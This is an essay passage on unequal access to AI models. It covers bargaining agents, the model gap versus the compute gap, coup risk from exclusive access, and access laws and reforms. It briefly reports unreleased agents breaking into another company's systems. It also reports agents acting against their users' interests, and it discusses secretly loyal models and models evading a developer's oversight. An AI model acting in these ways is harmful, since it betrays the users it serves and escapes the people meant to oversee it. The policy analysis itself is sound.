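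Sometimes it isn't clear which agent did better. Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* gave three Claude models the same list of 20 coffees 50 times each. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favoured the dark roast with the most reviews, while Opus 5 chose a medium roast 48 times. A customer who received either coffee would have little reason to distrust the model's choice.

Budget violations are easier to notice because they appear on a bank statement, so customers are more likely to leave an agent that makes obvious mistakes than one that always pays 2% too much.

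### Switching to a better agent

People with weak agents are much less likely to switch to better ones if they can't tell that they are losing, so the problem may not correct itself. Reviewers can inform them by running the tests that individuals can't, as they already do for cars and washing machines. Visa's comparison of shopping agents is an early example.

Reviews would help most with errors, which are easy to count. A ranking of bargaining skill would be less reliable, since a model can be good at selling and bad at buying, or do well against one opponent and badly against another. The ranking would also go out of date whenever a developer changed the model behind a product, and customers cannot easily detect such changes.

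People who know which agent is best may still be unable to use it. Anthropic's free plan includes Haiku but not Opus, and outsiders can't use a model that a company keeps for itself. Shops can also refuse agents. Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), whereas in October 2026 Shopify opened its catalogue to any agent.

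Upgrading to a stronger agent may not be worth the price for small purchases. At a saving of $2.45 per item, a buyer would have to make nine purchases a month to recover a $20 subscription. But avoiding a 2% overpayment on a $30,000 car would save $600. If providers sold access per transaction, it might make sense to pay for a strong agent only for large purchases.

Switching also helps less if the other side does it too. In Liang and Xu's study, the buyer's share fell from 41.9% when both sides had GPT-5-mini to 37.9% when both had GPT-5.2. But it would have fallen further, to 35.2%, if only the seller had upgraded. Each side therefore has a reason to pay for the stronger model even if the two upgrades mostly cancel out. Better agents could still benefit both sides by increasing the total gain and making fewer errors. A company may also keep an advantage by running more agents than its customers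 can. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) counts the number of agents as a source of inequality separate from their quality.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two proposed remedies: a basic agent service for everybody, and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Matching agents would work better between individuals than between a customer and a large company, because a customer who refuses to deal with stronger agents may have no other insurer or internet provider to choose from.

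The same paper leaves open whether inequality between agents would be worse than the inequalities that already exist, and argues that agents could reduce online platforms' power over their users. Someone who hates haggling, or has no time for it, may do better with a weak agent than with none. Project Deal didn't test this, because it had no market in which people bargained for themselves. In Shah and colleagues' house sale, sellers represented by two of the small models did worse than human sellers, but those models are older and weaker than Haiku 4.5.

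## Whether the model gap matters more than the compute gap

Many people who want everyone to have a personal AI agent hope these agents will protect users in dealings with companies and governments. One view is that an agent can do this only if it runs on a model comparable to the institution's, and that a comparable model matters more than comparable computing power. If so, money for public access should go towards giving people better models before giving them more use of the models they already have.

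The LessWrong post *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* comes closest to defending this view. Its author thinks most worries about people losing power to AI would go away if every human had a "competitive and aligned" AI representative. The post also recommends that companies release models more often, to narrow the gap between these representatives and the companies' internal AI.

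Krier puts more weight on the compute gap than on the model gap in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay written in a personal capacity while leading a policy team at Google DeepMind. Krier predicts that agents will become so cheap that wealth will hardly affect their quality, just as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Until then, Krier proposes that governments or charities give people a basic agent service or credits to spend on computation.

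### The argument

The case for putting models first has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some tasks that decide the outcome are beyond the weaker model, however much its user spends.
2. Institutions will use the better model on those tasks, either against individuals or without dealing with them at all.
3. When both sides have the same model, extra computation soon stops helping in a single dispute.
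4. Equal models therefore help individuals more than equal computing power does.

*Loyal Agents* (2026), a paper on training agents to protect the people they represent, includes a negotiation that is useful for testing whether the model gap matters more than the compute gap. A relocating tenant must sign a lease by 18 May and can pay up to $2,850 a month. The leasing office tells the tenant's agent that flats are in high demand, then asks about the tenant's timeline and whether they are looking at other properties. A full answer would reveal that the tenant is short of time and has no alternative.

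Suppose the landlord would accept $2,450 a month, which leaves $400 to bargain over. The lease is 60 pages long, and two of its clauses together would cost the tenant $3,000. The better model detects this trap on 60% of readings. The weaker model detects an ordinary trap on 6% of readings and never detects a subtle one. The landlord has the better model and enough compute for 100 readings, while a tenant with less compute can run three.

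| Tenant's agent compared with the landlord's | Monthly rent | Chance of noticing an ordinary trap | Chance of noticing a subtle trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same compute | $2,698 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Same model, less compute | $2,698 | 94% | 94% |
| Weaker model, same compute | $2,709 | 99.8% | 0 |
| Weaker model, less compute | $2,709 | 17% | 0 |

The rents use the shares of the gain that Liang and Xu measured when buyers using either a flagship or a smaller model negotiated with a seller using a flagship. They also assume that compute does not affect the price, because when Liang and Xu gave a model more reasoning effort, the agents agreed sooner but split the profit in much the same way. The table shows how the two gaps interact but not how large they are in real leases, since Liang and Xu studied supply contracts and the chances of noticing a trap are invented.

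### Tasks beyond the weaker model

The subtle trap supports the argument, because three readings by the better model are more useful than any number by the weaker one. With the ordinary trap, the weaker model does better with 100 readings than the better model does with three. But the tenant would have to sort real warnings from false alarms, and the weaker model may be bad at that too.

The first premise therefore depends on how many important tasks are like the subtle trap. Some probably are, since extra attempts barely helped cheap models with office workflows. But those experiments do not show how often an ordinary lease or insurance claim depends on something a weaker model can never find.

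The model gap changes the rent much less, by about $11 a month. It might matter more if the range of rents acceptable to both landlord and tenant were narrower. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that strong negotiators did about equally well at every price level, while weaker ones did better only on expensive items, where a wide range of acceptable prices made up for poor strategy.

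Keeping the deadline secret may matter more than either gap. In Liang and Xu's experiments, patience changed the buyer's share by about 40 points, which would be $160 a month on this lease. In *Loyal Agents*, Marin-8B-Instruct, a small model with 8 billion parameters, answered the leasing office with a procedural question and revealed nothing. This example, presented as a success, is little evidence of how often small models manage it, but it shows that an important task need not require a frontier model.

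### Whether institutions will use the better model

At Fable 5.2's list prices, using the better model to read a 60-page lease once and produce 10,000 tokens of analysis costs about 72 cents, so a landlord with thousands of dollars at stake has little reason to economise.

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, expects the imbalance between a company's AI and an individual's to be worse than the current one between their lawyers. Companies and individuals both rely on human brains today, so one person can sometimes outsmart a corporation. Kulveit expects the individual to lose if the corporation runs the best model at maximum effort and the individual runs a cheap one.

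In late 2026, a landlord usually can't buy a better model for reading leases than a paying tenant can. The restricted models mainly enable work in cybersecurity and biology. A tenant on a free plan may be behind, but can close most of the gap by paying. The case for a model gap is stronger for governments that see models before release, and for the developers themselves. It would also become stronger for landlords if developers began selling their best models only to selected businesses.

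An institution can also use a model without negotiating. A landlord could use one to set rents, screen applicants and decide who gets an offer, and refuse to bargain with anyone. A better agent might help a tenant find another flat, but it cannot make this landlord negotiate. One commenter on *The best approaches* similarly objects that an AI representative cannot do much for workers whom robots have replaced, because they have nothing to bargain with.

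### Extra compute in a single dispute

Each further reading of the lease is worth less than the last, because it helps only if all the earlier ones missed the trap. With the better model, the expected value of reading number n is:

$3,000 × 0.6 × 0.4^(n − 1)

The first reading is worth $1,800, the third $288, and the tenth 47 cents, which is less than it costs. A tenant with the better model should therefore stop after nine readings, having spent about $6.50. The landlord could afford a million readings but would gain almost nothing from the extra ones.

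This calculation treats the lease as fixed, but the landlord writes it. If both sides have the same model, the landlord can draft a thousand versions of the trap, test each one on that model and use the wording it misses most often. The tenant's agent will then notice the trap much less than 60% of the time. The tenant could also check the lease with a different company's model, which the landlord may not have tested. Housing law limits what a landlord can put in a lease, but the same tactic would work with any document that one side drafts and the other has to check.

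Compute also matters more in larger disputes. If a lawsuit involves a million documents, a side that reads ten times as many may find ten times as much evidence, until it has read them all. The third premise is plausible for a small dispute, such as one over a single lease, provided the richer side cannot use its compute to rehearse.

### A landlord with a million leases

Now suppose the landlord negotiates a million leases a year and learns from all of them. A tactic that raises the average rent by $5 a month costs each tenant $60 a year, too little for most people to fight over. The landlord gains $60 million a year and can spend much of it on finding the tactic. Returns may still diminish within each negotiation, but the landlord collects them on a million leases.

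The landlord can also measure effects that no tenant would ever see. Suppose rents for similar flats have a standard deviation σ of $100, and the landlord wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ of $5. The number of leases needed for each tactic is roughly:

16 × (σ/Δ)² = 16 × (100/5)² = 6,400

A million leases are enough for 78 such comparisons a year, but a tenant who signs one lease a year can't make any, even with the best model.

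These records could also become training data. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a buyer's agent with 30 billion parameters that learned from practice negotiations. On 128 new cases, each run four times, its reward was nearly double that of GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, the best of the models without this training. The new cases resembled the training cases, so the agent's lead could be smaller in a real market. Still, the result shows that a general-purpose frontier model can do worse than a smaller one trained for the task, and the landlord has the data and compute to train one.

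*Agentic Inequality* describes a possible feedback loop in which a large company uses its private data to make better agents, which attract more customers and produce more data. Equal access to general-purpose models would not break this loop.

Knowing more about the other side does not always produce a better deal. When Cosentino and colleagues told only the seller's agent what the buyer wanted, the buyer's results improved and the seller's did not, because the seller's agent made concessions without getting enough in return. This limits what a landlord would gain by giving its records to an ordinary model, but training an agent on the results of past negotiations could teach it to use those records better.

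Scale also lets an institution monitor everyone it deals with and contest every dispute with them. A landlord might let a $50 deposit dispute go if it would take an employee an hour, but not if an agent could handle it for a dollar. Tenants could use agents to contest charges just as cheaply, but they have no comparable way to counter monitoring. Reading 10,000 tokens a day about each of a million tenants would cost only $2,000 a day at 20 cents per million tokens. The landlord would not need a frontier model to do this, and having one would not make a tenant harder to monitor.

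This is the most serious objection to the argument, because all three premises could be true of each lease and the landlord would still gain most from its compute. It also suggests that giving each tenant more compute would not help much, because reading one lease a thousand more times does not reveal what other tenants pay.

Tenants could get that information by pooling their records. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition almost instantly to bargain with a factory that wants to increase its emissions. Tenants in one building could form a coalition too, and perhaps train their own agent. Kulveit doubts that individuals would coordinate as well as a corporation, whose agents can share information and strategy without conflicting goals. The landlord's existing tenants would probably cooperate more easily than applicants for the same flat, who are rivals.

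### Lags that close and budgets that don't

A model gap may be temporary. If public models are three to six months behind, a tenant who lacks the newest model in spring could have an equally good one by autumn. No similar process will close the gap between a $20 compute budget and a million-dollar one.

That is a good reason to worry less about tasks whose difficulty stays the same. If the tenant's model can interpret an existing lease now, it will still be able to next year. But in a contest, the landlord will also have a newer model by then. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that in areas such as cyber conflict and financial trading, there may be no fixed standard of "good enough", because how good one's AI has to be depends on the opponent's. It also warns that the effects of a permanent two-month lag could compound. Leicht is writing about countries, but a tenant faces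 a smaller version of the problem, since getting a better model in autumn cannot undo a lease signed in May.

Whether a lag in model access matters more than a difference in scale depends on how fast AI is improving. *Model access for third-parties* suggests that giving outside organisations the same models as insiders might be better than increasing their staff tenfold. If output is proportional to staff times the uplift from AI, this holds only when the insiders' uplift is more than ten times the outsiders'. Nardo expects that ratio to grow from about 2 to 60. On these figures, outsiders would at first gain more from ten times the staff, and would gain more from equal models only after progress had accelerated a great deal.

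The compute gap may also remain after the model gap closes. In *Cut Off*, Leicht predicts that everyone will have access to new models a few months after they are developed, but many will not have enough tokens to use them well.

### Good-enough models

For many everyday tasks, neither gap matters much. *When will language models be good enough?* describes a programming task that a weaker model with suitable tools would have done better, and suggests that someone asking for a recipe is unlikely to need a model that can settle open problems in mathematics. A tenant who wants a plain-English summary of the lease or a letter about a broken boiler probably doesn't need Fable 5.2 either.

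People may also have good reasons to accept a slightly worse result. According to *The Coasean Singularity?*, users of agents trade off decision quality against saved effort. Somebody starting a new job might pay $11 more a month to avoid a week of haggling.

Leicht rejects good-enough models for people with rivals, but the case for them is strongest when nobody is working against the user. When a landlord upgrades its model, a tenant's letter about the boiler doesn't get harder to write, but a trap in the lease might get harder to find, because the landlord can use the new model to hide it. The same model can therefore be good enough for writing the letter but not for checking the lease.

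### Instructions and loyalty

A weak agent with good instructions may do better than a strong agent with bad ones. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra found that who wrote an agent's instructions mattered as much as, and often more than, the information or code that the agents shared. They call the skill of instructing an agent "machine fluency" and suggest it could become a new source of inequality. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a competition with over 180,000 negotiations between human-prompted agents, in which warmer agents tended to do better.

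These results show that equal models do not guarantee equal outcomes, but not that instructions can make up for any model gap. Good instructions will not help an agent find a trap it cannot understand. Instructions are easy to copy, so a tenants' association could publish a good set for everybody. The landlord has the same advantage on a larger scale, because it can pay a specialist to write and test one set and then use it in a million negotiations.

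An agent must also be loyal to its user. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) tested agents that read a user's inbox and profile, searched a database and recommended a ranked list of choices. It found that an agent could act against the user's economic interest even when prompted to serve it. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) calls ensuring loyalty "far from solved" and warns that the profit motive will lead companies to build agents that favour the company. If the tenant's agent earns a commission from the landlord, a better model could leave the tenant worse off, because the agent would be more persuasive.

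### Why the two gaps are hard to separate

The argument treats the model and the compute as things that a government could equalise separately, but the best models usually need the most compute. With a budget of B and a cost of c per reading, the formula for repeated tries becomes:

1 − (1 − p)^(B/c)

A better model raises p, but it often also raises c. Suppose the better model cost $10 per reading and the weaker one 5 cents. A tenant with $5 could not run the better model even once, so a legal right to use it would not help them. The same $5 would buy 100 readings by the weaker model, and those readings would almost certainly find the ordinary trap.

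Kulveit's example of a cheap model facing the best one at maximum effort combines the model gap and the compute gap, as real cases often will. Some plans for personal AI need both a highly capable model and a lot of compute. *Guardian Angel*, for example, proposes a model that emulates its user's personality and values and directs many other agents on the user's behalf.

Each gap can also cause the other. When chips are scarce, developers may offer their best models only on expensive plans. A company with spare compute and good data can train a specialised model that nobody else has. Countries may be able to trade compute for model access. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht suggested that they build data centres for American developers in return for guaranteed access to frontier models.

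*All Watched Over* (2026), written by someone who works on AI safety, connects the two gaps to how developers improve AI. Intelligence grows with the resources put into it, so systems keep getting larger and more expensive, and the few parties that can afford them may capture all the economic value they create. *All Watched Over* argues that laws and institutions can prevent this and that no party should have "a monopoly on intelligence".

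Although the two gaps are entangled, we can still ask whether a particular tenant would gain more from a better model or a larger compute budget at a given time. At late-2026 prices, a tenant with the better model needs only a few dollars' worth of compute to have it read a lease thoroughly. The better model therefore matters more for that task, as long as the tenant also gets enough tokens to use it. If frontier models became much more expensive to run, the budget could matter more.

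### When each gap dominates

The claim that the model gap matters more than the compute gap is most plausible for a single contest in which the weaker model cannot do something essential, and least plausible when an institution uses AI on a whole population.

| Condition | Gap that matters more |
|---|---|
| The weaker model almost never finds the right answer, or its user cannot recognise it | Model |
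| The opponent adapts, and both sides can afford all the compute that would help | Model |
| AI progress accelerates while the access lag stays the same | Model |
| The weaker model is sometimes right, and checking its answers is cheap | Compute |
| The user has the right to use the best model but cannot afford to run it for long enough | Compute |
| One side can test its documents or tactics many times before the other side sees them | Compute |
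| An institution deals with a million people and learns from the results | Compute, together with the data it collects |
| An institution monitors many people with a model that is already good enough | Compute |
| The task is routine and nobody is working against the user | Neither |

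## Exclusive access, concentrated power and the rules proposed

A tenant whose landlord has a better AI model can lose money. Some researchers fear a much greater harm, that a small group with sole use of the best AI systems will take control of a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, contains this argument.

### From exclusive access to illegitimate power

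In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers had to obey orders to march on parliament, and officials had to keep working for the new rulers. If enough of them refused, the attempt failed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could do much of this work, so a few people could take power without persuading many others to join them.

They see a danger in AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, in loyalties that somebody secretly trains into a model, and in exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking. All of these could occur together, but only the danger from exclusive access depends on who gets which model. That part of the argument has four steps:

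1. A small group has sole use of AI systems that are much more capable than anyone else's.
2. Those systems can do work for which the group would otherwise need thousands of people.
3. The bodies meant to check the group, such as courts, regulators and the armed forces, cannot detect or resist what it does without comparable systems.
4. They cannot get comparable systems in time.

Suppose a company's leaders use an internal model to break into the email accounts of the officials who regulate them. The regulator investigates with a year-old model, which may be unable to recognise the method the newer model used. The leaders can also have thousands of copies of the internal model remove traces of the break-in, draft legal objections and look for compromising material about the investigators. The regulator still has legal authority over the company but may be unable to use it.

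The argument's first step is not true of late 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI released their newest models within two weeks of each other, and Project Glasswing alone has admitted about 200 organisations. A three-month lead today would be useful but probably not overwhelming, so the argument depends heavily on whether progress accelerates.

A company's leaders also need electricity, chips and staff, and a government could cut the power to their data centres. That offers no protection if the government itself has exclusive access. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about heads of state and military officers as well as company leaders.

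A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, applies the argument to Mythos. It claims that the model makes attacks on important digital infrastructure quicker and easier, so a coup would need fewer participants. The plotters might not need overwhelming force if they could cause disruption at the right moment. The post argues that Glasswing matters because it gives companies that run such infrastructure privileged access.

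This argument seems right about the direction of the effect. But Glasswing's members would be poorly placed to conspire, since many are commercial rivals and Anthropic monitors how they use the model. The argument applies better to Anthropic's own staff, who have the model without needing anyone else's permission.

### How this differs from commercial advantage

Most organisations with access to a restricted model only want to do better business. A bank that uses Mythos to fix its software may suffer fewer break-ins and win customers from a bank that lacks access. The second bank's shareholders lose money, but courts can still rule against the first bank and voters can elect a government that regulates it. Power becomes illegitimate when the group that holds it can escape those checks.

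A commercial lead can turn into that kind of power without a coup or any unlawful contract. If one company's model became so much better than the others that the army, the tax office and the courts all relied on it, a government might not dare to enforce the law against the company.

The remedies differ too. A business at a disadvantage can often wait a few months for a better model or sue later for unfair treatment. Waiting or suing does little against a group that has already taken control of the courts, so rules against illegitimate power have to work before anyone abuses a lead.

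### Private gatekeepers and the danger of wide release

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, worries more about companies deciding who can do research than about coups. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he warns of a "permissioned frontier", where researchers need a few companies' approval to work with the best systems. Universities produced many of the ideas behind modern AI but, he says, can hardly get access to the systems built on them.

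Konwinski's main example is Anthropic's abandoned plan to weaken some of Fable 5's answers without telling users. He objects less to the decision than to the company's assumption that it was entitled to make it. He thinks many leaders of AI companies are thoughtful, but argues that "good intentions are not a governance system". He also argues that safety improves when many researchers can look for mistakes, as it did in medicine and aviation.

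Konwinski compares AI to the early internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open to everyone when telecom companies had reasons to close them. The comparison supports his point about innovation but is weaker on safety, because a future model without filters might help a novice make a biological weapon, which a web protocol does not do. Konwinski accepts that more capable systems could enable such attacks, and he does not call for openness at any cost.

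The reply to critics of exclusive access is that wide release also endangers the public, because a single malicious user may be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose one user in a million would use an unfiltered model to cause a catastrophe and would succeed. With n users, the probability of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^n

That is about 1% with 10,000 users, 63% with a million, and nearly 100% with 50 million. The calculation uses an invented one-in-a-million rate and leaves out what defenders could do with the same model, but it shows why developers might reasonably refuse to sell some future model to everyone.

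Checking power takes far fewer users than a public release would reach. No group has sole use of a model if courts, rival companies, auditors and several governments have it too, and these institutions might need only thousands of accounts in total. The danger of misuse is therefore a strong argument against releasing some models to the whole public, but a much weaker one against giving them to independent institutions. Whoever decides which institutions count as independent would still hold a form of power.

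Leicht suggests reducing the danger directly. If governments screened orders for the materials needed to make biological weapons, and would-be importers of models secured their data centres, developers would have fewer reasons to restrict access.

### What the law requires now

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), signed into law on 29 September, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally, such as a model getting around the company's oversight.

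Large developers must also assess the risks of internal use and send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The Act lets officials pass incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature but does not mention passing on the summaries.

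The Act requires developers to disclose more about a restricted release than about a model they use only internally. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, even if the public can't buy it. Supplying a model mainly so that others can evaluate it does not count as deployment. A developer that deploys a model must publish a transparency report with the release date, the intended uses and, for large developers, summaries of its risk assessments.

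The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also covers only some of the harms in the coup argument. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A group that used a model to blackmail judges might cause none of this. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

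Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. The law protects employees who assess critical safety risks when they report serious dangers to certain authorities. This protection may do more to uncover hidden problems than the penalties do.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025) promise their evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, "the model version(s) with the fewest safety mitigations implemented". Without this clause, evaluators might test only whether the filters work and never learn what the model could do if somebody bypassed them.

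The companies also have to keep detailed documentation, which the EU's AI Office can ask to see. The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries of their risk reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive information.

Signing the Code is voluntary, because companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules since 2 August 2026, and its powers include requesting access to models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It is less clear how much these powers help with models that never go on sale in Europe. Under the Code, a developer's own use of a model counts as use, but the AI Act obligations listed in *Beware delaying public deployment* are conditions for deploying a model on the EU market.

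New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, the act has the same requirements before a public release as California's law, so developers must publish safety information about a model they release.

These laws give officials information and, in Europe, give evaluators some access. None of them gives the public a right to use a frontier model, so a company can obey them all and never sell its best model.

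*Beware delaying public deployment* warns that such laws could widen the gap, because they make public release harder without slowing internal use. The California law probably has only a small effect, since a developer can publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model, and the law also covers some internal risks. The post raises the same worry about making developers liable for substantial harm, on the grounds that internal use does not cause direct harm. But OpenAI's unreleased agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, so liability could discourage careless internal use too.

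### Published criteria and a right of appeal

The least disruptive reform would make trusted access predictable. A developer would publish what applicants must prove, give reasons for each rejection and let an independent reviewer overturn rejections. A competition regulator could enforce these rules against companies. When the government decides who gets access, the reviewer could be a judge with security clearance, who would see the classified threshold without publishing it.

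In an interview with Leicht, 80,000 Hours cited a Wired report that the June order against Fable was partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the US administration alleged had ties to China. If the report is right, with a published rule on foreign ties, Anthropic would have known in advance whom it could supply, and SK Telecom could have answered the allegation.

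Review takes staff time, and impostors can use detailed criteria to work out what to fake. Delay is a bigger problem. If the public gets a comparable model after four months, an appeal that takes three months leaves a successful applicant with one month of advantage. Reviewers would need to decide within days, or grant limited access while they consider a case. Vague criteria would also defeat the reform, because a company could reject almost anyone and still claim to have followed its rules.

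### A maximum lag

A law could limit how long a developer may use a model internally before offering it to others. After that, the developer would have to release the model, give it to a list of independent institutions or stop using it. *Beware delaying public deployment* proposes the strictest limit, zero, for models close to automating AI research.

A fixed limit becomes less strict as AI improves faster. The table shows how many times longer insiders' time horizons could be than outsiders' under a three-month limit.

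| Horizons double every | Ratio that a three-month limit allows | Limit needed to keep the ratio at 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 | 3 months |
| 2 months | 2.8 | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 1 month | 8 | About 3 weeks |

A limit on the ratio would avoid this problem, but the regulator would have to measure internal models' capabilities repeatedly. Even a limit in months requires knowing when internal use began, but California's transparency reports only have to give the model's release date. Requiring developers to publish both dates would add almost no burden and give outsiders the first reliable data on the lag.

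The main risk of the rule is that it could force a developer to release a dangerous model. A deadline that forced OpenAI to sell GPT-6.1 Astra despite its safety test results would have been harmful, so the alternatives to release are essential. But a safety exemption would give a developer that wants to keep its model a reason to exaggerate the danger.

Developers could also avoid the deadline by changing the model slightly and claiming it was new. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* partly addresses this by generally treating versions with different training, tools or safeguards as the same model. A regulator would still have to prevent nominal releases, such as those with prices so high or usage limits so low that nobody could do serious work with the model.

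### Parity for auditors and safety researchers

Outside researchers need access to models both to study them and to use them as research tools. Auditors checking whether a model is dangerous may need versions without safeguards, records of its reasoning and the ability to train it further. If safety researchers have to work with much weaker models than a developer does, their work may fall behind the systems it is supposed to make safe. The European clause on evaluators helps only with studying models.

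Even organisations that study the models get different levels of access. METR has said that OpenAI let it test GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards before release. That summer, Apollo Research did not have access to Fable 5 without the model's strict filters on AI research.

A parity rule would give approved auditors any version of a model that the developer's own staff can use, on the same day and at the same price. Regulators could require the auditor's confirmation before a developer uses the model internally, so a company that refused access would lose that use. The rule would raise the risk that somebody steals the model or learns trade secrets, but the increase could be small if the approved outsiders are few compared with the developer's staff and follow the same security rules.

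Auditors might not report a failure of parity if they depended on the companies they audit. An auditor that expects to need access next year may hesitate to complain about poor access this year. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, but free use of a very expensive model could also create dependence. A public fund could pay for auditors' access instead.

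The Code also allows exceptions to its requirement for outside evaluations, and an online encyclopaedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists two. A company need not use independent evaluators if it shows that its model is as safe as one that already complies, or if it cannot find a suitably qualified evaluator. The second exception could become common if developers give so few outsiders access that hardly any gain the experience needed to qualify.

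### Access for courts, legislatures and opposition parties

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups. A constitutional version of this proposal would guarantee courts, legislatures and opposition parties access to the best model the executive uses. A legislature's staff could use it to examine the government's budget or a surveillance programme, and an opposition party could use it to look for weaknesses in a proposed emergency law.

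If 500 legislative staff each used 10 million tokens a day at Fable 5.2's average price of $16 per million, computing would cost $80,000 a day, or $20 million over 250 working days. Specialists and secure computers would add to that, but the total would still be a small expense for a large country.

Keeping this access independent would be harder. If a ministry ran the service, ministers could read the opposition's questions or switch the service off during a crisis. The law should give the money and the contract to a body that the executive cannot dismiss, and the developer should not be able to read what users write. The independent body would then have to watch for misuse itself, as Anthropic now does with Mythos.

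Lawmakers would also have to decide which parties qualify. Requiring a party to hold seats would exclude new parties, but if registration were enough, criminals might qualify by founding a party. A reasonable compromise would give all qualifying parties the best general-purpose model and reserve dangerous capabilities for a legislature's security-cleared staff.

If the law worked, the executive would no longer have sole use of the model. But the law would have little effect if the same party controlled the executive and the legislature, or if the executive ignored the courts. A model secretly loyal to its developer would also have that loyalty in every institution that used it. Supplying models from at least two competing developers would reduce this danger.

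### Data centres in exchange for access

Countries outside the United States cannot order an American company to serve them, so Leicht proposes that they bargain for guaranteed access. A country would offer land, fast permits and cheap or reliable electricity for a data centre, and the developer would promise to sell its models there on the same terms as in the United States. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggested that countries offer about a gigawatt of capacity, built within one to two years.

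Breaking the promise would mean losing the power supply, which would leave the owner with an expensive data centre it couldn't run. If the US government tried to block access, the companies would have a reason to lobby against the restriction. Leicht prefers contracts with companies to agreements with Washington, because the US government may bring unrelated issues into the talks. He says it brought up food safety standards during the negotiations over a UK–US technology deal.

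The threat to cut off a data centre's power works only if it hurts whoever breaks the promise. A cloud company may own the data centre while an AI developer rents it, so the contract would have to make both responsible. A power cut would also harm local businesses that use the data centre. The developer knows this, so the threat is weak unless the government is willing to accept that harm.

Equal terms also don't guarantee access. Leicht points out that when Fable was offline everywhere, a contract promising a country the same access as the United States would not have helped, because the United States had no access either. He also thinks a country would need more than a data centre to get access to restricted models. If it wanted its companies in Glasswing, it would have to agree on security standards, which would inevitably cover ties to China.

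None of the agreements Leicht discussed had yet secured such a guarantee, including the data centre deals in Norway and the United Arab Emirates. The fallback is for middle-sized powers to build their own frontier model, which he estimates would cost about $500 billion over four years. Trading data centres for access is far cheaper, but it would not help an opposition party or an independent auditor unless the host government shared its access.

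### Open weights as a floor

A floor on public access would ensure that everyone could run a model no more than a set time behind the frontier. Governments could pay for an open-weight model or require developers to publish their models' weights after a year. Because nobody could withdraw a model once its weights were public, a floor is the only one of these proposals that does not depend on a gatekeeper's continued cooperation. It would also be fairly easy to enforce, since anyone could check whether a developer had published the weights and compare their output with that of the service it sells.

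The same permanence is the main drawback, because nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. Leicht warns that an open model four months behind the frontier would give defenders only four months to prepare for each dangerous capability before terrorists and hostile states had it too. It would also leave developers only four months to earn money from a model that nobody else could offer.

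He distinguishes two ways of staying four months behind. A team can develop its models independently, which costs almost as much as leading, or it can learn from the leaders' models, partly by training on their outputs. The second way is cheaper but requires access to those models. If developers stopped selling their best models or blocked this kind of copying, the open models would fall further behind when excluded users needed them most.

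Konwinski's proposal comes close to guaranteeing researchers a minimum level of access. He wants a research commons in which academics and companies share frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models, paid for by governments, philanthropists and industry. He concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest companies. California has taken a small step with CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, but the law requires only a framework for it, and only if legislators provide the money. Extra computing power would narrow the compute gap, but it would not give researchers a better model.

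A guaranteed minimum level of access to AI models protects people who need a good model more than people who need the best one. It would let a small court review documents even after every company had refused to serve it, though the court still couldn't detect what a government was doing with a model a year ahead of its own.

### How open models and access rules interact

*Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?* (Tanabe, 2026), published by the Daiwa Institute of Research, a Japanese think tank, describes three scenarios based on when models comparable to those at the frontier become widespread and how strictly developers and governments control access. In the first, controlled access expands and works. In the second, governance fragments into an unstable two-tier system. In the third, governance erodes and AI becomes broadly available in practice.

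Combining the two factors gives four cases, which fit the scenarios roughly as follows:

| | Comparable models spread late | Comparable models spread early |
|---|---|---|
| Strict access rules | Controlled access works, and excluded users wait a long time | Two unstable tiers: restrictions bind law-abiding users, while others download an equivalent |
| Loose access rules | Two unstable tiers: access depends on which developer or country an applicant deals with | Almost anyone can use the capability |

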